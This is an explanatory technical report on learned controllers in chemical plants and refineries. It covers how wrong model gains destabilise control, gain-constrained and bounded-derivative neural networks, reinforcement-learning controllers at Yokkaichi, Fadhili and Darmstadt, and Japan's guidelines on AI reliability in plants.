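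Their main example is Chevron's polyethylene reactor at Cedar Bayou, Texas, which had seven inputs and five outputs and made about 230,000 tons a year. Pavilion reports that the variance of the melt index (a measure of how easily the melted plastic flows) fell by half, that grade changes took half as long, and that unscheduled shutdowns stopped. Halving the variance shrinks the typical swing by about 30 percent. The controller had been running for two years, and operator acceptance was high. These are the supplier's figures, and Piche and colleagues do not explain which periods they compared or what else changed at the plant.

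### A good fit with the wrong gain

Pavilion's engineers built the Chevron model without special tests on the reactor. They trained the network on two years of records, which contained every product the reactor made. Operators' corrections can make such records misleading, as with reflux on the methanol column.

A made-up example shows what a controller would then do. In a polyethylene reactor, more hydrogen gives shorter polymer chains and a higher melt index. Suppose that, near a target of 20, the melt index $M$ depends on the hydrogen flow $H$ and on an unmeasured disturbance $d$, such as an impurity in the feed:

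$$M=20+2\,(H-20)+d$$

The true gain is +2. When the melt index falls, operators add hydrogen, but cautiously, so they correct only part of the disturbance. If they follow the rule $H=20-0.4\,d$, the plant records look like this:

| Disturbance (not recorded) | Hydrogen | Melt index |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 22 | 19 |
| −2.5 | 21 | 19.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 19 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 21 |

In the records, high hydrogen always goes with a low melt index. A network trained on them would learn $M=30-0.5\,H$, which fits every row perfectly but has a gain of −0.5. It would fit records held back from training just as well.

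Suppose engineers connect the network to a controller on a day when the disturbance is −2.5, hydrogen is at 21 and the melt index is 19.5. The controller cuts hydrogen by 1, to 20, to raise the melt index by half a point, but the melt index drops to 17.5. Most MPC products add the gap between measurement and prediction to later predictions, as Qin and Badgwell describe. This correction leaves the model's gain unchanged, so the controller, which now needs to raise the melt index by 2.5 points, cuts hydrogen by another 5. The melt index falls to 7.5. The next cut would be 25, which is more hydrogen than the reactor is receiving.

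In general, if $e$ is the distance from the target, $g$ the true gain and $\hat g$ the model's gain, the distance after a full correction is

$$e'=\left(1-\frac{g}{\hat g}\right)e$$

A model gain of 4 instead of the true 2 only makes the controller slow, because each move removes half the error. With a model gain of −0.5, each move multiplies the error by five. Any negative $\hat g$ makes the error grow, and taking smaller steps only slows the growth. The error also grows if the model gain has the right sign but is less than half its true size, because each move overshoots the target by more than the error it was correcting. Engineers can therefore tolerate a fair amount of error in the size of a gain, especially if the model overestimates it, but they need the sign to be correct.

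Inputs that move together cause a related problem. If operators always raise hydrogen and another feed by the same amount, gains of 2 and 0, 5 and −3, or −1 and 3 all fit the records equally well. The network may learn any of these pairs.

Chevron's records were probably better than those in the example, because a grade change alters the hydrogen for a reason unrelated to disturbances. A plant that makes one product all year has few such changes.

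### Plant step tests

The most direct remedy is a deliberate trial, as at the chip plant. In the hydrogen example, raising the flow by 1 while the disturbance stays constant would show the true gain of 2.

A full test takes a lot of time and labor. Qin and Badgwell describe a typical one, in which engineers step each input 8 to 15 times, usually one input at a time, and watch the plant 24 hours a day for 5 to 15 days. The effect on the output should be at least six times as large as the noise. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but their moves must not be correlated with one another.

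A step test measures gains only under the conditions at the time. A reactor with gains that vary tenfold would need a test for each group of grades, and would make off-specification plastic during many of those tests. Piche and colleagues write that testing in several operating regions was not well accepted and was usually impractical. They therefore took the plant's dynamics from a test in one region and its gains from historical data, which made a separate check on the gains more important.

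### Training with a penalty on forbidden gains

Eric Hartman of Pavilion published such a check in 2000. The fullest description is in a patent by Hartman, Piche and Gerules (2006), *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*. Their example of misleading data comes from a stirred tank in which an automatic controller adds acid whenever the pH rises. In the data, more acid therefore goes with a higher pH, even though acid lowers pH.

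Engineers enter a minimum and maximum for each gain they know something about. Often they know only the sign, and leave the other limit at infinity. The training program then minimises

$$E=\sum_p\left(t_p-y_p\right)^2+\lambda\sum_p f\!\left(\frac{\partial y_p}{\partial u_p}\right)$$

Here $t_p$ is the measured output in record $p$, $y_p$ is the network's estimate, and $f$ is a penalty that is zero while the gain is within its limits and grows as the gain moves outside them. In the patent's scheme, the weight $\lambda$ rises by about 30 percent after a training round in which a constraint fails without improving, and falls slowly once the constraint holds, so that the constraints override the data when the two conflict.

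If inputs have moved together, the penalty selects the correct gains from the many sets that fit equally well, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. If operators' corrections have reversed the relationship, the penalty makes the network fit the records less closely. In the hydrogen example, requiring a gain of at least zero would produce a gain of exactly zero, which is useless for control because the network would predict that changing the hydrogen has no effect. With limits of 1.5 and 3, the gain would settle at 1.5. Each move would then overshoot the target, leaving an error a third as large as before. But the typical error on past records would be 2.8 points, compared with zero for the network that ruined the product.

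In such a case, the useful number comes from the engineers' limits, not the data. A penalty can't make up for what the engineers don't know, so if they enter the wrong sign, the program will enforce it.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the limits hold everywhere. The program usually accepts a constraint even if 10 to 20 percent of the training records violate it, by any amount, because forcing every outlier to comply can badly distort the model. To cover conditions missing from the records, the program also applies the penalty to random combinations of inputs. This needs no measured outputs and probably helps a good deal. But seven inputs at ten levels each give ten million combinations, and training can sample only some of them.

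### Networks with built-in limits on the gain

Paul Turner and John Guiver of Aspen Technology thought sampling was not good enough. In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, they give ten reasons why nobody should use an ordinary neural network in a controller that directly affects a plant. They compare such a network to a valve that sticks at random and sometimes opens when it should close. The sticking refers to networks with S-shaped units, which flatten out beyond the training data. The model's gain there approaches zero, and because the controller divides by the gain, its moves become enormous.

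Aspen's earlier product, Aspen Target, had a safeguard against this. According to Qin and Badgwell, it calculated a confidence index and gradually turned the network off when the index was poor, so that the controller relied on a linear model. Turner and Guiver argue that needing such measures counts against the technology, and ask who would feel safe in a car whose driver needed them. Piche and colleagues, by contrast, cite limits on the gain as a reason users accepted the network. Both groups were selling a product. Turner and Guiver's objection is a good one if the safeguard has to act during normal production, but a safeguard that acts only in rare conditions is like any other fallback in a plant.

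Turner and Guiver's alternative replaces the S-shaped curve with its integral. With one input and one unit, the model is

$$y=a+b\,u+c\,\log\cosh(w\,u+v)$$

and its gain is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial u}=b+c\,w\,\tanh(w\,u+v)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so the gain lies between $b-|cw|$ and $b+|cw|$ for every value of $u$. One of Turner and Guiver's charts shows $y=\log\cosh(u)+1.1\,u$, which has a gain close to 0.1 far to the left, 1.1 in the middle and close to 2.1 far to the right. Both ends are almost straight lines with a positive slope. For a larger network, the program adds up the units' contributions to find the limits, and during training it allows only weights that keep those limits within the engineers' bounds.

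This guarantee about the model is stronger than the one a penalty gives, and it holds in every condition, including those without data. The engineers may still have chosen the wrong bounds, and the gain within them may be inaccurate. A straight line beyond the data may also be wrong, as with Dow's short formulas. In their 2005 journal article *Introducing the bounded derivative network*, Turner and Guiver accept that extrapolation is typically not an advantage unless engineers understand the process completely.

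Fixing the sign of a gain everywhere also means that the model cannot accurately represent some plants. More air makes a furnace more efficient until there is enough to burn all the fuel, after which extra air only carries heat up the chimney. A model whose gain must be positive cannot describe both the rise and the fall in efficiency. The conference paper calls the design a "universal approximating architecture", but *Computer method and apparatus for constraining a non-linear approximator*, the patent by Turner, Guiver and colleagues (2004), says it is not a universal approximator. The patent is correct for a network with a fixed sign. Hartman and colleagues later added an option for the sign to change once, which they say is enough for the overwhelming majority of processes.

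Another problem remains when a controller handles several outputs. Suppose one unit of hydrogen raises two outputs by 2 and 4, and one unit of another feed raises them by 1 and 2. Every sign may be correct, but both inputs raise the outputs in the same ratio, so the controller can't move one output without the other. If it tries, it calculates enormous moves. Turner and Guiver criticise ordinary networks for this problem and point out that limits on individual gains don't prevent it. Their own bounds also apply to one gain at a time, so unless the bounds are narrow, the criticism applies to their network too. Many MPC products deal with the problem separately by penalising large moves or by not trying to control combinations of outputs that barely respond.

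### Bounded networks in polymer plants

Turner and Guiver report over 30 applications in polymer production, including one at a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, run by the chemicals company SABIC. An IT manager at SABIC credits the controller with faster grade changes and less off-specification material but gives no figures, and the chart of grade changes comes from a simulation. Because this is a supplier's account with a customer's endorsement, it is evidence that the plant used the controller, but not of how much the plant gained from it.

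Dow provides a more independent account. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes how the company, which had stopped using neural networks in its soft sensors, used a bounded derivative network to control seven reactors in series. Laboratory results arrived every 12 to 24 hours, and a change in reactor temperature took two to seven days to affect them. Gains varied by a factor of up to 20. With such delays, a controller could make several moves in the wrong direction before anyone saw the effect of the first.

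Dow's engineers first trained the network on about 50,000 cases simulated with their existing, validated model of the reaction chemistry, rather than on plant records. A simulation can vary temperature independently of everything else, so its results don't contain operators' corrections. The engineers then tuned the network against plant data. They also plotted its gains over the whole operating range to check that each output always rose or always fell as temperature or level increased, as in the chemical model.

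By November 2014 the controller had been in continuous use for two years. Dow gives no figures for product quality, but says control was better than when engineers used the chemical model offline to choose temperature targets. The case is good evidence that engineers who distrust neural networks will accept one in closed loop if they can compare its gains with something they already trust, though few plants have a validated chemical model for that comparison.

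At Siemens, Minin and Lang extended the design in *Monotonic Recurrent Bounded Derivative Neural Network* (2009). They warned that control can become unstable if a model does not respond in the required direction.

### Closed-loop optimisers in refineries

Neural networks now also set targets in refineries, where the software company Imubit is a prominent supplier. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026), written for the company, justifies their use much as Pavilion did, on the grounds that cracking units, furnaces and catalytic reactors are deeply nonlinear.

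The reason for using neural networks in control has changed less than the method. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, describes how engineers build one of these optimisers. They first make soft sensors from years of operating and laboratory data, then train a deep neural network on plant history to act as a simulator. They use reinforcement learning to train a controller in that simulator. Pavilion's software calculated each move afresh from its model, whereas this method does most of the calculation before the controller is installed in the plant.

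The controller normally sits on top of existing systems. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* says the controller writes to the plant's MPC or ordinary control computer minute by minute, within limits the plant's engineers set. The company recommends starting in advisory mode, with experienced operators evaluating each suggested change.

Published results come mostly from the supplier. PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* reports over 90 closed-loop applications and gains of $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel. At a refinery that processes 100,000 barrels a day, that would be $11 million to $18 million a year. PTQ (2025) reports 2 percent more throughput on one debutanizer column. Senior operators there checked the model's predictions and took part in training sessions, which increased their confidence in it.

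Reinforcement learning doesn't correct wrong gains in the simulator. If the simulator has wrongly learned that less hydrogen raises the melt index, the controller will learn to cut hydrogen to raise it, and years of simulated practice will only reinforce the mistake. Imubit says first principles guide its models. A buyer would want to know whether that guidance limits the gains everywhere or only influences them during training.

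Whether operators' checks expose a faulty network depends on what they check. In the hydrogen example, checking what the network predicted if hydrogen rose by one unit and everything else stayed the same would have exposed the fault at once, because any experienced operator knows what should happen. Comparing predictions with past records would not have exposed it. Advisory mode can also expose such a fault, because the plant's response to each accepted suggestion is a small step test. However, operators will tend to reject the suggestions that would reveal the most serious errors.

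### Learning within a familiar structure

Some researchers instead start from a controller that engineers already understand. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) write that the main barriers to reinforcement learning in chemical plants are poor interpretability and distrust of the exploration phase, when a controller tries untested moves. They build a neural network that initially makes the same moves as linear MPC, then add units with opposite weights, which cancel until training changes them.

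The controller therefore starts with the gains of its linear model, which engineers could take from a step test. But its initial guarantees apply to that model, not to the real, nonlinear plant. Further training can change its responses, and Braniff and Tian say the assurance that it will stay at least as good as linear MPC is heuristic. They tested the controller on a simulated pendulum and a simulated reactor.

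*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* keeps more of the familiar control structure. Many batch plants follow a recipe, such as "raise the feed at this rate until the reactor holds this much", while simple feedback loops keep the temperature at the recipe's setpoint. In the paper's method, a neural network chooses the numbers in the recipe and the settings of the main temperature loop, but can't change the steps. The simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 such numbers. The network chooses them phase by phase, so an engineer could read the five numbers for the first phase before it began.

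The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network sets the feed and the cooling directly. Of the 288 networks they trained this way, only 58 could finish all 50 test batches within five hours each, and the best still broke a limit in 1.5 percent of the recorded states. The best recipe-based networks broke no limits and finished batches, on average, more than an hour sooner than a fixed recipe did.

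The comparison is good evidence that the structure makes learning easier, but the evidence on safety is weaker. Training penalised violations without ruling them out, and 50 batches without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 6 percent. The researchers also used their own fixed recipe, and one that a plant had refined over many years might be harder to beat.

The structure gives engineers a simple way to prevent a response in the wrong direction. The sign of a feedback loop's gain determines whether the loop adds or removes heat when the reactor is too hot. If engineers allow only gains with the correct sign, faulty training can't make that loop heat an overheating reactor. The recipe's other numbers still depend on the simulator, which the researchers used for both training and testing, so their results don't show what the network would choose for a real reactor with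 fouled cooling surfaces.

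## Reinforcement learning on a distillation column at Yokkaichi

Since early 2022, a learned controller has moved two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, without an operator approving each move. The control-system company Yokogawa supplied it to the chemicals company JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The controller learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and is not a neural network. Most controllers of this kind have run only in simulations, so more than four years on a working column is unusual.

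### Why operators moved two valves by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the column separates them well only if its liquid level and heat supply are steady. Waste heat provides some of the heat, and steam provides the rest.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored coverage of Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, reports that operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to try to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. These aims conflict because more heat boils off more liquid and lowers the level. Changes in outdoor temperature made the adjustments harder.

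An ordinary feedback loop can hold a level with one valve, but it can't balance the level against the cost of steam. MPC can do that in principle, so its failure here is harder to explain. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story about the plant, staff say they had tried to automate the valves with both the DCS and advanced process control, but they don't describe those attempts. The case is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning worked where this plant's earlier controllers hadn't, not that it would outperform a good nonlinear MPC like the one at Dow.

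Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the team chose this column because it didn't want to replace controllers that already worked well. The choice also reduced risk, since the operators knew how to run the valves by hand and could take back control of them.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that rates each result. For a column, the program reads the state $s$ (the level, temperatures and flows) and chooses an action $a$, such as opening one valve slightly. The simulator calculates the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. Over many trials, the program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total of

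$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$$

The factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. At 0.95, a reward 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. Later rewards must still count, because a move that corrects the level now may waste steam for the next hour.

Engineers write the reward, and small changes to it can change what the controller does. Suppose the reward is minus the level error in percent, minus $w$ times the steam flow in tonnes an hour. One policy keeps the level within 2 percent using 4 tonnes of steam an hour, and another lets it stray by 5 percent but uses only 1 tonne an hour. With $w$ at 0.5, the first policy scores −4 and the second −5.5, so the controller learns to hold the level. With $w$ at 2, the scores are −10 and −7, so it learns to save steam. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm with Yokogawa,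 and one of its professors, Takamitsu Matsubara, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning (Yokogawa, 2023).

### The update rule

The algorithm is called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, a doctoral thesis at the Nara Institute, describes the version that preceded the "factorial" part. The program gives each action in each state a score $\Psi(s,a)$ and chooses actions with probability

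$$\pi_k(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\eta\Psi_k(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\eta\Psi_k(s,b)}}$$

Let $M\Psi_k(s)$ be the average score in state $s$, weighted by these probabilities. After round $k$ of training, the new score is

$$\Psi_{k+1}(s,a)=\Psi_k(s,a)+r(s,a)+\gamma\,E\left[M\Psi_k(s')\right]-M\Psi_k(s)$$

Here $E$ is the average over the possible next states. An action's score rises if its reward and the prospects in the next state together exceed the average score in the current state.

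The rule comes from an objective that subtracts a penalty from the reward when the new policy differs from the old one. A smaller $\eta$ makes this penalty larger. Suppose the level is slightly high and the program can close a valve a little, leave it alone or open it, for rewards of −1, −2 and −4. All the scores start at zero, so each action has a one-in-three chance. If we ignore future rewards and set $\eta$ to 0.5, the chance of closing the valve rises to 55 percent after one update and 71 percent after two. With $\eta$ at 5, it would rise to 99 percent after one update.

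A quick jump to a new policy is risky because the program's early results come from few trials and may be unreliable. The program also collects its next data by following its current policy, so a bad jump can leave it gathering data in conditions that don't matter. In Cui's simulation of a 40-jointed robot arm, the method reached the target in 77 percent of attempts, compared with 22 and 2 percent for two similar methods without the penalty.

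The column has too many possible states for the program to keep a separate score for each. Cui estimates the scores with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are:

$$\Psi(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_n\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a state together with an action, the $x_n$ are stored cases from earlier trials, the $\alpha_n$ are fitted weights, and $\rho$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program stores a new case only if the existing ones represent it poorly. For a five-jointed arm, the program needed fewer than 200 stored cases, while a fixed grid used 78,125 functions and gave worse results.

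The just-in-time soft sensor at Oita also relied on similar past cases, but with Cui's kernel, every term approaches zero far from the stored cases. All actions then get nearly the same score, and the controller has no good basis for choosing. The simulated trials therefore have to cover the conditions the real column will operate under.

The "factorial" part handles the large number of possible actions by splitting them up by valve. Ten valves with five settings each have almost ten million combinations but only 50 individual settings. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) also split up the actions in a closely related algorithm, described in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*. It performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. The split probably mattered much less at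 Yokkaichi, where there were only two valves to control.

Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of FKDPP's inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials because Yokogawa built its knowledge of plant control into it. That would remove one of the obstacles that Bloor and colleagues identified. But a trial can be long. In Cui's smaller arm experiments, each of the 50 rounds of training contained 500 steps.

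### From advice to closed loop

The project began in August 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers built a simulator of the column from plant data and trained the controller in the simulator.

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes described the plan in March 2021. The companies would test the controller on a year of data from the real column and restrict its output to the equipment's safe operating range. Operators would use the output as a reference and decide whether each proposed value was appropriate.

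A year of records covers every season, so it can show whether the controller proposes sensible values in both January and August. But past records can't show what would have happened if the operators had followed the controller when they disagreed with it. Those disagreements matter most, because a controller that always copied the operators would save no steam.

According to Control Global, engineers also reviewed the controller's moves using their own knowledge of the process. If they found the behaviour hard to explain, or couldn't see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training the controller.

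The model then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months allows about 17,500 small step tests. Sakura said this long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. He didn't say how many proposals the operators rejected, which would be the best single measure of their agreement with the model.

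The controller ran the column in closed loop for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that no operator took over and that the column made no off-specification product. Yokogawa (2022) called the test a world first, based on its own market survey.

Thirty-five days without a failure is a short record, and it covered only winter. At the usual 95 percent confidence, it is consistent with a controller that fails every 12 days on average. The six months of advice before the run and the year of operation after it are better evidence of reliability.

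### Limits and a way back

The controller can act only within rule-based limits. The DCS alarms and interlocks work as before, and operators can switch the controller off and return to normal DCS operation. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said.

When Yokogawa asked plant staff whether they had been concerned about AI controlling a real plant, one answered that they'd had "no worries at all", since they could stop it. This fallback is a good reason to accept a trial, but it works only if someone notices in time that the controller needs stopping. Kanokogi says plant personnel still have to monitor the process from the control room, as they do with PID and advanced process control.

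### Operators asked whether they could stop it

Someone on the production team told Yokogawa that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. The operators were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The team says they now feel comfortable leaving it on.

Nobody took over from the controller, but some operators called because they wanted to, and they apparently felt they had to ask first. They were presumably told to leave it on, since it kept running. In Lee and See's terms, the operators relied on the controller before they trusted it, so the unbroken run isn't evidence that they trusted it throughout.

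It is also a little worrying that the operators asked. They are supposed to be able to stop the controller whenever they think they need to, and a phone call takes time. They may have hesitated because the companies were trying to show a long continuous run, or because they had been told the controller was safe. A plant that relies on operators as a fallback should make clear that they can switch to manual without permission and without spoiling the experiment.

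Their later comfort with the controller is easier to explain, since they had seen it make odd-looking moves many times without harm, whereas the operators in Lee and Moray's pasteuriser study had to regain trust after real faults. Staff also said they could learn from watching the controller, and that it can operate two valves at once, which a person can't.

It is harder to say whether their trust is now calibrated. One member of staff put the controller's reliability at "100%". No record could support that figure taken literally, since even four years without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of one every 16 months or so. However, the same person, discussing a replacement model, said the plant could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work, which suggests confidence in a proven version more than blind faith in AI.

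### A revised model and a year of operation

The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance. According to the customer story, a more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022. Yokogawa had revised it using ENEOS Materials' data on how the first version behaved.

Yokogawa (2023), by contrast, lists robustness among the benefits and says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during the shutdown. Matsubara also says that the model worked "as is" after the maintenance. Perhaps the old version still worked and the companies replaced it anyway, or perhaps they count both versions as the same model. If the plant needed a revised version, the shutdown is evidence that the companies maintained the model well, but not that the model works on a changed plant without revision.

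Over the following year, the controller kept the column stable as the feed changed from day to day and the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer. On 30 March 2023, the companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller.

In 2026 Sakura said the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problems caused by the model. This is the strongest evidence in the case, because a company might run a 35-day experiment for publicity but has little reason to let a poor controller run a production column for four years.

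The controller stays within about 5 percent of the target level, and staff would like to narrow that to 2 percent. They also want to use the technology in the polymerisation plant downstream, though they expect that to be difficult.

### Forty percent of which steam?

The companies report that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. The reduction is therefore not 40 percent of the plant's steam, and may not be 40 percent of the column's. For example, if maintaining the level took a quarter of the column's steam, the column would save 10 percent overall.

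Operators who can adjust the valves only every 15 minutes have good reason to use extra steam, because it protects the product until the next adjustment. A controller that reacts more often needs a smaller margin. Some of the saving may therefore come simply from automating the valves, and a conventional controller might have achieved part of it if the plant had managed to make one work.

Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that ENEOS Materials calculated the 40 percent figure itself. That makes it somewhat more credible than a supplier's estimate, since the customer pays for the steam. But the companies don't give the tonnes of steam used before and after, or explain how they allowed for weather and production rate. It is safe to conclude that the controller saves steam, but much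 riskier to expect a 40 percent saving at other plants.

### Who tells the story

Nearly everything known about the Yokkaichi controller comes from Yokogawa and its customer. Yokogawa published the press releases and the customer story and sponsored the conference coverage. The trade magazines interviewed Yokogawa employees. Even the government's description summarizes what the two companies planned to do.

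Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the test for Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering at the JSR business, had also served together on the committee that wrote the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability in plants. This probably helped the project, because both had already thought carefully about what could go wrong. But it means the government's use of Yokkaichi as an example of reliability assessment is not an independent endorsement.

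The accounts are more believable where they include details that don't help to sell the product, such as the nervous phone calls. The long operating record would also be hard to invent, since many people at the plant would know if the controller were usually off. The claims about the size of the saving and the absence of problems most need an outside check. A record of every time operators switched the controller off, and why, would help with both.

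### Several controllers at a Saudi gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP controllers jointly run the acid gas removal unit. Such a unit uses an amine solution to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heats the solution to drive out these gases so that it can be reused.

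This is harder than controlling the column at Yokkaichi because the controllers have to coordinate. If one changes how much amine circulates, another may have to adjust the amount of steam that heats it. Each controller has to adjust for changes the others make as well as for changes in the weather and the feed.

Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. The work at Fadhili had three phases. The companies optimised one section after another until the controllers ran the core of the process, whereas at Yokkaichi the controller gained more authority over the same two valves in steps. The announcement doesn't mention a period in which operators entered the controllers' proposals by hand.

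The first results showed 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa said that a detailed evaluation was still under way, although its chief executive had already said the results exceeded expectations. The percentages are smaller than the 40 percent at Yokkaichi, but the savings could be worth more money if they apply to the whole unit. The two sets of figures can't be compared because the announcement gives neither the baseline nor the length of the trial.

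Gopalakrishnan said in December 2025 that a deployment typically takes one to two years. The Yokkaichi project took about 17 months to reach closed-loop control. He said customers were hesitant for good reason, because they need to run their plants safely and without interruption. He thought a few years of AI systems that only gave advice had made them more comfortable with letting one act.

### Better in simulation, worse on the real system

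*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* gives a more critical account of a different deployment. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt used reinforcement learning to run the heating network of their research factory. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which make electricity and heat from gas. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, normally trains a neural network.

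The learned controller was compared with the factory's ordinary rule-based one, first over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real network.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real network: rules | Real network: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
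| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours; longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18 percent and did better than the rules on everything except wear from frequent starts. On the real network, it did slightly better on carbon dioxide and no better on anything else. The test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost may be due to chance. The temperature shortfall was more than three times as large as with the rules, which is harder to explain this way.

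The researchers had carefully calibrated their simulator, and over two days its totals for gas and electricity were within about 6 percent of the measured ones. Evidently, a controller trained on a simulator that gets the totals nearly right can still work less well on the real equipment. Gopalakrishnan says that FKDPP avoids depending too heavily on the simulator's accuracy. The Darmstadt result doesn't refute him, because it concerns another algorithm, but it gives buyers a good reason to ask for evidence from the plant.

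Several differences could explain why the Yokkaichi controller did better. Its task was narrower, with two valves to adjust and no electricity prices to anticipate. Engineers and operators spent six months checking its proposals on the real column, and later revised the controller. It also replaced manual adjustments, which were easier to improve on than the expert-designed automatic controller used for comparison at Darmstadt. Selective publication probably matters too, because suppliers rarely issue press releases about controllers that did worse than the old ones. Results like Darmstadt's may therefore be more common than they are in published reports.

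In Darmstadt, the rule-based controller took over automatically if the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, and it kept control until the temperature was back in range. Nobody had to decide whether to intervene or call a manager. This kind of fallback suits a single temperature with clear limits, but it would not detect a controller that wastes fuel while staying within those limits.

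The learned controller also kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, and it never used the second heat and power unit. The researchers warn that behaviour so different from the familiar rules may make operators less willing to accept a controller. Here the operators would have had good reason for reluctance, because the controller kept the network stable but took no advantage of changing electricity prices. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the valve movements that prompted operators to phone were harmless and probably useful. An operator can't tell these cases apart by how unfamiliar the moves look, and needs to see how they affect the level, the product and the steam bill.

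## The Kawasaki refinery and Japan's guidelines on AI reliability

At a refinery in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, a learned controller moves 13 valves at once on the unit that distils crude oil, compared with two valves on one column at Yokkaichi. The refiner ENEOS developed the Kawasaki system with the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks. During development, the companies assessed it under guidelines that three Japanese ministries and agencies had written to help plant owners judge the reliability of AI. The guidelines rely mainly on interlocks and other conventional protection for safety, because the ministries and agencies thought it difficult to ensure a high level of safety with a learned model alone.

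### Why plant owners wanted guidelines

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes comments from industry interviews. One plant owner would use AI only on non-critical equipment, because nobody had assessed its reliability well enough for important equipment. The owner added that unimportant equipment may not need inspecting at all, which would leave little use for AI. Another owner feared huge losses if an AI fault stopped the plant, and found it hard to provide the assessment that other departments in the company would want. A supplier had trouble convincing customers that its AI was reliable.

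Plant owners also tended to demand "100% accuracy". The council considers this impossible in principle, because a model is trained on only a sample of what can happen in a plant. It recommends setting a lower accuracy requirement for the model and relying on existing safety systems and people for the rest.

The council published the first edition in November 2020 and revised it in March 2021. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency told prefectures and fire services about the revision in *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), an advisory notice. Companies therefore don't have to follow the guidelines, though they still have to obey plant safety laws. The guidelines cover only wrong judgements by a model, so companies have to deal separately with broken hardware, hacking and operating procedures.

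### From users' needs to developers' work

The method has three stages. Quality in use is what the users need from the whole system, usually expressed in words. External quality is what the model's output must achieve to meet that need. Internal quality covers how developers choose the data, build and test the model, and maintain it.

For example, ENEOS and Preferred Networks wanted to minimize the number of alarms operators had to respond to, according to the Liaison Council's summary of their assessment. The corresponding external quality was a near-zero number of DCS alarms caused by disturbances. To achieve this, developers need training data that cover disturbances such as changes in the weather, and that coverage is a matter of internal quality.

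The guidelines list eight internal qualities. Developers have to define the conditions the model will face, plan data for the risky ones, collect enough data for each, and keep the conditions in realistic proportions in the data. The model has to perform well on test data and respond similarly to similar readings. The software has to work correctly, and the company has to maintain the model's quality as the plant changes.

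Some of these aims conflict. Suppose a refinery uses ten kinds of crude oil and switches from one to another every three days. There are 90 possible switches but only about 120 a year, so some may occur only once a year or not at all. Data in realistic proportions would contain almost no examples of these. Adding simulated examples would fill the gap, but the proportions would then no longer be realistic. The council leaves developers to find a balance.

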